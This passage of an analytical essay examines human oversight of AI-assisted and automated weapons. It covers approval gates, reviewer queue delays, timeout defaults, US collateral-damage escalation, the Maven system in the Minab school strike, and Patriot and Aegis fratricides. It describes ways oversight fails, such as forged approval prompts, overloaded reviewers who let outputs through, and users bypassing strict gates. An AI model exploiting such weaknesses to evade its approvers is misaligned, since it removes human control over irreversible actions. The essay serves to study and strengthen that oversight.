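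Fatmi does not specify who should receive an escalated case, which is understandable because the answer depends on the organization. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher levels of review, and that no model output trigger force directly. The recipient also needs powers beyond approving or refusing a request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists stopping the agent, pausing its work and removing its access to tools. A junior analyst who may only forward a strike request, or who has to justify every refusal to an impatient superior, has much less power than the system diagram suggests.

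A language model usually writes the description of its own proposed action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds these models and runs their tools, warns that a calm description can accompany a dangerous command. It therefore requires an approval request to show the software's own warning before the agent's words. Errico wants approvers to have the full context of the action, and notes that attackers can forge approval prompts so that a person sees one action and approves another. For a strike, the officer should at least be able to see the original images and reports, including any that the software left out of its summary.

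Some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the person edit the action before approving it. An officer who can choose a smaller munition or a shorter time window can fix a bad proposal without rejecting it. The gate should then test the edited version from the beginning, as *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) requires for civilian agents.

### How long the reviewer has

Besanson treats escalation as a queue and compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action. In one example, any purchase above €50,000 waits up to 600 seconds for a manager and fails if nobody answers. If the usual wait is longer than the limit, oversight is ineffective even if a manager is on duty. The trigger and the staffing therefore depend on each other, because a rule that sends more cases to people also makes every case wait longer.

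Held cases can miss their deadlines even when a reviewer can handle them faster than they arrive. In an invented example with illustrative figures, an average of 20 held cases arrive each hour, and each has a five-minute deadline. One reviewer can review 24 an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. The average case still takes 15 minutes from arrival to decision, and about 72% miss the deadline.

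The calculation uses the simplest standard model of a queue, with a single server. If λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can clear, the mean time from a case's arrival to its answer is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1 / (24 − 20) = ¼ hour, or 15 minutes

On average, there are five cases at the reviewer's desk. Since 20 pass through each hour, each case stays an average of 15 minutes. The review takes two and a half of those minutes, and the rest is waiting. Cases sometimes arrive close together, and the reviewer clears the backlog slowly because they can handle only four more cases an hour than the average number that arrive.

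The share of cases that take longer than a time t is:

P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Five minutes is one twelfth of an hour, so the exponent is −4/12 and about 72% of cases finish late. For 95% to finish in time, μ − λ must be about 36, so the reviewer must clear 56 cases an hour, or one roughly every 64 seconds.

| Illustrative desk | Mean time in system | Cases later than five minutes |
|---|---|---|
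| 20 cases an hour, one reviewer clearing 24 | 15 minutes | 72% |
| 22 cases an hour, same reviewer | 30 minutes | 85% |
| 10 cases an hour, same reviewer | 4.3 minutes | 31% |
| 20 cases an hour, two such reviewers | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 20 cases an hour, one reviewer taking 64 seconds a case | 1.7 minutes | 5% |

Adding two cases an hour doubles the average time. Adding a second reviewer helps far more than doubling the staff would suggest, but almost a fifth of cases are still late.

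These results depend on several assumptions. Cases arrive independently, at a steady average rate. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The reviewer takes cases in order, works at the same average pace and finishes every case, even after its deadline. If every review took exactly two and a half minutes, the mean time would drop to just under nine minutes. If the software withdrew each case at five minutes, the reviewer would spend no time on expired cases, and about 30% would miss the deadline instead of 72%. In combat, delays would probably be longer than calculated here, because one enemy movement can produce many proposals at once.

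The least realistic assumption is that operators work at a constant pace. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which an operator's speed depends on how busy they have been. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the operator can also rest, skip a task or check it less carefully. The model in *Queue & AI* (2026) suggests that when attention is scarce, a rational reviewer lets more outputs through unchecked, examines only the riskier ones, and spends less effort on each.

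A busy desk may therefore meet its deadlines because the reviews have become worse. The 64-second figure is the pace the reviewer must keep, and it doesn't show whether anyone can judge a strike in that time. Very short reviews are a central issue in the Lavender case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and how often reviewers override the machine. It also suggests planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. If there are more requests than reviewers can handle, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people.

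### When nobody answers

A timeout rule determines what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond in time, and when reviewers are busy it may settle more cases than they do. Most of the civilian designs stop the action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats silence as a rejection that is attributed to no individual. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organization choose between ending the action and continuing to hold it. Practice seems to lag behind the designs, since *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely.

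Besanson rejects the alternative of letting the action proceed, because the human check would disappear exactly when people are overloaded. At the invented desk, if 20 cases arrived an hour and the software acted on any whose review was unfinished after five minutes, about six of the 20 would go ahead. If arrivals doubled to 40 an hour, about 19 would. Under a rule that stops the action, those cases would be blocked instead. An enemy who could flood the queue with false targets could therefore cause unreviewed strikes under the first rule, or keep the system from acting under the second.

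For a planned strike on the rocket launcher, stopping is the better default. The crew may lose the target, but they can usually propose another strike, whereas they cannot undo one that has been carried out. If the strike went ahead by default, the person who wrote the timeout rule would also have approved it, perhaps months earlier and without knowing that the village existed.

A held strike should expire if no one approves it in time, because conditions at the target can change. An officer who clears a backlog after an hour might approve a strike on a place that has since filled with people. A late approval should either have no effect or send the proposal through the gate again with new information.

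A gate that stops too many actions also leads users to look for ways around it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records one observation of harmless requests pushing people towards a more permissive setting. Errico sees the same tension between asking so often that the system becomes unusable and asking so rarely that dangerous actions get through.

### Failing closed against an incoming missile

A gate "fails closed" if the action does not happen when the gate breaks down or nobody answers. Zabolotnii concedes that failing closed can do harm, for example by delaying medical care or denying someone a service. But doing nothing is a reasonable safe state for a purchase order, and usually for a planned strike.

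A ship under attack may have no such state. Suppose its radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds, but the invented reviewer needs 64 seconds for a single case. If the gate blocks the ship's gun because nobody answered, the missile may kill the crew. If it lets the gun fire and the radar was wrong, the gun may shoot down a friendly helicopter. Nobody can undo either result. Besanson's remedies for a slow queue include denying the action or blocking it outright, and here either would let the missile hit the ship.

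The meaning of "closed" also depends on how the engineer words the request. If the software requests permission to fire and gets no reply, failing closed means holding fire. But if the gun is already in automatic mode and an operator's request to stop it needs a superior's approval, a gate that denies unanswered requests will keep the gun firing when the superior doesn't reply. Denying every unanswered request is therefore not enough, and designers have to state which physical outcome they want. A command to cease fire should probably need no approval.

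One way to avoid the queue is to approve firing in advance, as captains already do with automatic guns. The captain sets the conditions, and the gun may fire within them unless the captain vetoes it. However, nobody then makes a fresh judgement about each target.

Designers could also handle an operator's silence differently from unclear sensor data. If the captain does not respond but the radar track clearly meets the approved conditions, the gun fires. If the sensors give conflicting readings of what is approaching, it holds fire and warns the crew. This is more sensible than a single timeout rule, but it still leaves the ship undefended against a missile that its sensors cannot identify. How much of that risk is acceptable depends on what else is flying nearby.

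## How United States strike approvals pass up the chain of command

US forces were referring decisions about lethal force up the chain of command long before anyone designed software gates for AI agents. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it will harm. For years, if the estimate exceeded a set number, the decision passed from the officer in charge to someone more senior, sometimes the Secretary of Defense or the President.

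*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) lays out this system in detail. It is an instruction from the office of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. A classified edition has since replaced it and changed at least one important rule.

The estimate of civilian harm comes fairly late in the process. Under joint targeting doctrine, staff first develop a target by working out what it is, where it is and what the enemy would lose with it. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then vet it, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. A further step, validation, checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may attack. The people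 who estimate civilian harm mostly take these earlier results as given.

### Places that forces may not attack

The no-strike list records places that American forces may not attack. Its most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. A second category covers homes, markets, power stations, and food stores. The commander responsible for a region approves its list, which for the Middle East is the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM). Staff must check each target against the latest list before an attack.

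If a proposed target matches an entry on the no-strike list, the strike can't go ahead, no matter how few people it would be likely to kill or how much risk the officer running the operation is willing to accept. The list only forbids aiming at the places on it, so a strike on a lawful target next to a hospital can still go ahead, with the hospital included in the estimate of civilian harm.

A place can also lose its protection, as in the Joint Staff's example of a school that an enemy uses to store weapons. Before forces may attack it, the regional commander or a designated representative must change its status, record the date and reason, and move it to the target list. Only they can do this, unless a higher authority assigns the power to someone else. The Secretary of Defense and the President can also change which kinds of place the list covers.

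Forces may attack a listed place without waiting for the paperwork if the strike cannot wait and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place for a military purpose, or if troops are under fire from it. The decision then moves down the chain of command, to people with less time and probably less information. The Secretary can restrict this freedom in the rules of engagement.

### One warehouse through five levels

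Suppose the drone crew that found a rocket launcher near a village later traces the launcher's spare rockets to a concrete warehouse in a nearby town, across the road from a three-storey block of flats. The distances and population figures in this example are invented, because the military restricts access to its tables of weapon effects.

At Level 1, an analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the warehouse and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Without both, the process stops. The analyst also asks whether civilians use the building, since a target with both military and civilian uses goes to Level 5 automatically. Next, the analyst marks a danger area around the warehouse, large enough for almost any conventional American weapon, and checks it for protected places and hazards such as toxic chemicals. If the area contained none, forces could use nearly any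 conventional weapon. But the flats are inside it, so the result is "high", which at this stage only means the analyst must continue to the next level.

Level 2 assumes a guided weapon, which shrinks the danger area. Level 3 also specifies the warhead and fuze, in this case a 500-pound bomb that explodes inside the warehouse. This shrinks the danger area further, but the flats are still inside it. At all three levels, the danger area ends where a person standing unprotected in the open would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

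Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building. The analyst considers how well the flats would withstand the blast. The bomb must explode inside the warehouse or underground. The flats are still too close. If a busy outdoor market had been within the Level 3 danger area, the target would have needed a Level 5 estimate whatever the Level 4 result.

At Level 5, the analyst estimates the number of casualties for each affected building:

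casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The flats have 15,000 square feet of floor space, of which 40%, or 6,000 square feet, is in the danger area. The invented population table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two during the day. The casualty factor is 1 because part of the building is in the inner half of the danger area. It would be 0.25 if only the outer half reached the building. The estimate is therefore 6 × 4 × 1 = 24 casualties at night and 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 during the day.

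The analyst compares these figures with the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a threshold set in the rules of engagement for each operation. With a threshold of 30, the final result is "low" at any hour and the decision stays with the commander who already has authority over the strike. With a threshold of 15, that commander may approve only a daytime attack. With a threshold of zero, the result is "high", and only the Secretary of Defense or the President can approve the strike unless they have delegated that power.

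The threshold determines who decides on a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful. Twelve civilian casualties might be excessive for a few crates of old rockets, even where the threshold is 30. The Joint Staff call the casualty estimate one input among several and leave the judgement on proportionality to the commander. They also say that the estimation method should not be the only reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target.

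| Check in the 2015 instruction | If the target fails it | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | The process stops | No one, until somebody identifies the target |
| Valid military target under the rules of engagement | The process stops | No one, until somebody confirms that it is valid |
| Not on the no-strike list | The attack stops | The regional commander or a designated representative, by changing the place's status, with two exceptions for urgent cases |
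| Imagery no more than 90 days old | The analyst warns the commander of the added risk | The joint force commander or a formal representative, who can extend the limit to 180 days |
| Estimated casualties within the threshold | The decision moves up | The Secretary of Defense or the President, or someone to whom they have delegated it |

Some targets also go up the chain of command despite a low estimate. For example, a strike whose effects might cross a border goes through a separate review for sensitive targets.

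### From 30 in Iraq to no fixed number

The threshold came out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, according to an account in Defense Daily by Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the drone cell that night. The general in charge wanted to fire, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that four people near Omar might be civilians. Gersten insisted they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and several months later CENTCOM held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, partly so that commanders could act without such arguments.

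For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 civilian casualties. Defense Daily does not name who had to approve strikes above it. In the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the article reports, a commander whose strike exceeded the limit had to appeal to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the Secretary of Defense or the President. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

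Gersten was a deputy commander in that campaign and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian casualties. By Gersten's account, Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

This could mean that the escalation was a formality, or that Gersten brought Austin only the cases he could defend and dropped the others. A record of approvals can't show which is true, because it leaves out the strikes nobody requested. Still, an officer who has to call a four-star general for approval must at least put a number on the expected harm and take responsibility for it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch made a similar point to Defense Daily, describing the threshold as a way to force a conversation about civilian casualties. But if Gersten remembers correctly, the senior officer played a very small part in that conversation.

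Critics of the threshold disagreed about how low it should be. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians. The Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. The current instruction is classified, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when a strike now needs higher approval.

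### Errors that make a strike look safe

Even a careful estimate is incomplete, because the Joint Staff excludes weapon malfunctions and civilians whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as people walking or driving past. It also excludes secondary explosions, which is a serious omission for the warehouse because it is full of rockets.

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 showed that an approver can lack a critical fact even when the approval process works as intended. An American aircraft dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers. According to the Pentagon, as reported by Defense Daily, the bomb also set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating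 officer concluded that he would have refused had he known.

The population figures may also be wrong. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census data. He also said that the Pentagon never checked its estimates against actual deaths, partly because it had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates its methods, but that measuring how well one particular tool reduces casualties is generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm. Unless the Pentagon checks its estimates against actual deaths, a commander has little reason to trust that an estimate of 12 is roughly correct.

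Misidentified targets are an even larger problem. According to a footnote to the 2015 instruction, they cause most incidents of collateral damage. In the example, the analyst counted people in the flats but not in the warehouse, because the target file described it as a purely military building. If the warehouse had become a school, the estimate would still be 24 at night and 12 during the day, because it would not include the pupils.

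An outdated file can therefore defeat several safeguards at once. The no-strike check will miss the school if nobody has listed it. The casualty estimate will be too low, so the strike may stay below the threshold and never reach a senior officer who could ask what the building is. Escalation based on expected casualties works best when staff already understand the target, so it does little in the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

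Recent imagery can help correct a mislabeled building only if somebody looks at it and questions the label. The Joint Staff tells commands to use images no more than 90 days old for the estimate, but an analyst who has only older ones may continue after warning the commander. The limit covers only imagery used for the estimate, and the instruction explicitly sets no schedule for updating the underlying intelligence database.

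### Maven and the path to approval

Software already does part of this work. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine had made collateral damage estimation more automated. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers more of the process. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven.

Maven combines images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one map and marks objects that recognition software has detected. A user can turn a detection into a proposed target. Staff then use a shared workflow to add information, match the target with a weapon and send the proposal to a person with the authority to approve the strike. Used this way, Maven is a decision-support system.

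A shared workflow saves staff from copying coordinates between programs, which removes a common source of error. It can also bring a mistake to the approver faster, and each completed step can make the proposal look more reliable. This risk depends largely on whether the software requires a new check of the target or only displays the existing record. CENTCOM's settings for these checks are not public.

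### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children, at the school and a pharmacy next door. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

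Within two weeks, on 11 March, The New York Times reported that military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that the United States had opened a formal investigation.

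The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July they demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told NBC that the inquiry was unusually complex because the school was near an active missile site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to WMAL. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

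Most of what is known about the role of AI comes from officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg that month. According to a Chinese summary of their account, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

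That missing connection probably mattered a great deal. The 2015 instruction requires no-strike lists to be kept in the central database. It also requires staff to give a protected building on a military base its own entry, and to assume the building has a protected function unless they confirm otherwise. If the 2019 note never reached the central database, staff could have checked the no-strike list correctly and still missed the school. It isn't publicly known whether the school was on the list.

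The officials also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. This situation closely resembles the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described, in which the makers know a system's limits while its users overrate it. Even if Palantir is right about its obligations, someone at CENTCOM needed to know that Maven would not flag these problems.

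CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account. According to The New Arab, three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different programs or different kinds of warning. If CNN's sources are right, the software warned staff but let them continue, and the remedy would be to replace the alert with a block. A block based on a file's age seems to fit the test that Koch proposed for civilian agents, since software can read the date, the rule is clear, and nobody can undo a strike.

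Blocking every old file would cause problems, especially at the start of a war, when commanders may have hundreds of targets prepared years in advance. Staff under pressure might renew the dates without looking at new pictures. A useful block would therefore require a recent image and the name of the person who examined it.

The reports do not show that AI chose the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter (Erfan, 2026), blames AI in its headline, but its text also lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Officials have not said publicly whether Maven proposed the target, what casualty estimate accompanied it, or how senior its approver was. So it is unclear whether anyone escalated the decision, or whether an outdated file made escalation seem unnecessary.

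CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, because software that compares new pictures with old records might well detect a football pitch on a supposed military site. But some staff had already assumed that software was doing this kind of check. The new checks will protect civilians only if CENTCOM holds a strike when the software finds a mismatch, until a named person has resolved it.

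## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can launch missiles by itself while its crew watches. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Several inquiries followed, so much is known about how supervision by veto worked in both cases.

### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

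A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. Its software classifies each object on the radar, largely by how it flies. The battery also sends the object a radio query called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A missing reply counts as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

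The crew see the resulting classification as a symbol on a display. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

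*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, on which these two modes are one step apart. But if the operator does nothing before time runs out, the battery holds fire in one mode and launches in the other.

The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to intercept ballistic missiles too fast for step-by-step human control, so they switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the apparent success led the Army to trust that mode far too much.

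By 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The jet had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet.

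The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply, had about one minute to decide, and launched. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

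The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's transponder had passed a check before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a failed transponder. The Patriot battery could send only the encrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

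The battery was also short of information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its normal links, not that the missile launched itself. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile but did not specify the operating mode. Hawley writes that batteries remained in automatic mode after this loss, which suggests that this one was already in that mode.

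The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the crew's training and the planning of flight routes. Its most useful finding is probably that if the crew had waited, the software would likely have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed.

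### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until a person made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

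That confidence may have been misplaced. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile tracks. If that happened here, the reports had a common cause, and the second did not independently confirm the first. Hawley also attributes the false track to radar interference. IFF offers little protection against this kind of error, because a nonexistent missile has no transponder.

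The tactical director at the battalion then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found White's F/A-18, and the interceptor killed him.

Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC story on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that staff violated procedures in doing so. This is closer to Hawley's version, in which nobody decided to fire, than to the Post's account, in which a person mistakenly decided to fire.

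There was little time to veto the engagement. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement while the missiles were in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline no one.

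### Crews trained to trust the machine

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, concluded that the problems had begun years before 2003. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix this and training courses did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system "without question". They trained mostly with fixed drills, which made them good at routines but gave them little practice in doubting what they saw. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley calls the result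 automation bias, which psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments.

Hawley had made much the same argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, so it was not a product of hindsight. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The evidence that better training would have changed the outcome is weaker. Crews with the same habits also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and there is no group of better-trained crews to compare them with. Ding doubts that experience would have helped much, since operators had so little time and information to override the classification. He puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, which users tested only when it was nearly finished. Hawley also criticizes that process.

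The two losses probably call for different remedies. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have doubted the Tornado's symbol, but they would have risked their lives by holding fire. The F/A-18 error looks easier to prevent. A display that warned "automatic mode: ready means fire" might have been enough.

After the 2003 incidents, the Army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included similar incidents in its courses, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure.

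### Would human approval have prevented the losses?

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery does, but requiring a person to approve each launch might not have prevented the shootdowns. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, based on a wrong symbol and the lack of a transponder signal. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had deliberately added a human step, but it failed because the person in charge of it misunderstood the mode.

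The strongest evidence against relying on human approval is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, when its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could automate much of an engagement, but people made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

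Ding recounts that Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported it descending. Crew members also remembered a military identification code, but according to Snopes every console showed a code that civilian and military aircraft share. The ship sent seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airline pilot was most likely to answer. Some of these errors got into the first official statements. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the aircraft as diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Navy's own investigation found it was climbing and inside the corridor.

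Investigators at first attributed this to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence to fit that expectation. Later studies gave more weight to overload and poor displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves, in combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The software may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. An operator who looked up the old number would then have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

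A fully automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner, because a machine can record the correct altitude and still misclassify the aircraft. But the Vincennes crew shot it down despite having accurate data, full authority to hold fire and roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew, so human approval alone would not reliably have prevented the losses of 2003.

The same problem recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and judged the incident entirely avoidable.

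An approver with information the battery lacked might have saved the Tornado, but a second person looking at the same symbol would have added very little. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a view of the wider airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. Escalation to battalion headquarters could have provided that view if the communications links had worked.

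### When a machine should fire first

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

Hawley still supports automatic fire in some situations, especially saturation attacks, when too many missiles arrive at once for operators to handle one by one. In such an attack, an operator's trusting the machine too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

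Figures from the Defense Science Board allow a rough estimate of the danger to friendly aircraft. The Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles against some 41,000 coalition sorties. Let S be the number of friendly sorties, M the number of enemy missiles engaged, and f the chance that a battery fires on any one sortie. The share of engagements that hit friends is then:

share = fS / (fS + M)

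Two losses in 41,000 sorties make the error rate, f, about 1 in 20,500. This is remarkably low, but two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were still against friendly aircraft. The lower rows of the table keep this rate and change the circumstances.

| Case | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Expected friendly losses | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
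| Nearly empty sky (invented) | 400 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Saturation attack (invented) | 41,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Two events are a small basis for a rate, and many of those sorties never came near a Patriot. Even so, the comparison shows why an automatic mode suited to a massed attack was a poor match for Iraq. In a massed attack, hesitation would be far more dangerous, but the system would be no more accurate and the same two aircraft would still be lost. Keeping friendly aircraft out of airspace where Patriots may fire reduces those losses, which is why the Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

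The case for letting a machine act first is therefore strongest when a missile will arrive before a person could learn anything useful, and when no friendly or civilian aircraft in the area flies like one. Ballistic missiles over an empty sea come close to meeting both conditions, but anti-radiation missiles over a busy air base do not, especially if the software's criteria cover every such missile in the world. Commanders can reduce the risk of error by fitting those criteria to the enemy they face and by using automatic mode only while they expect an attack. They also have to make sure everyone who can ready a launcher knows which mode it is in.

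## Israel's Lavender system and approval at volume

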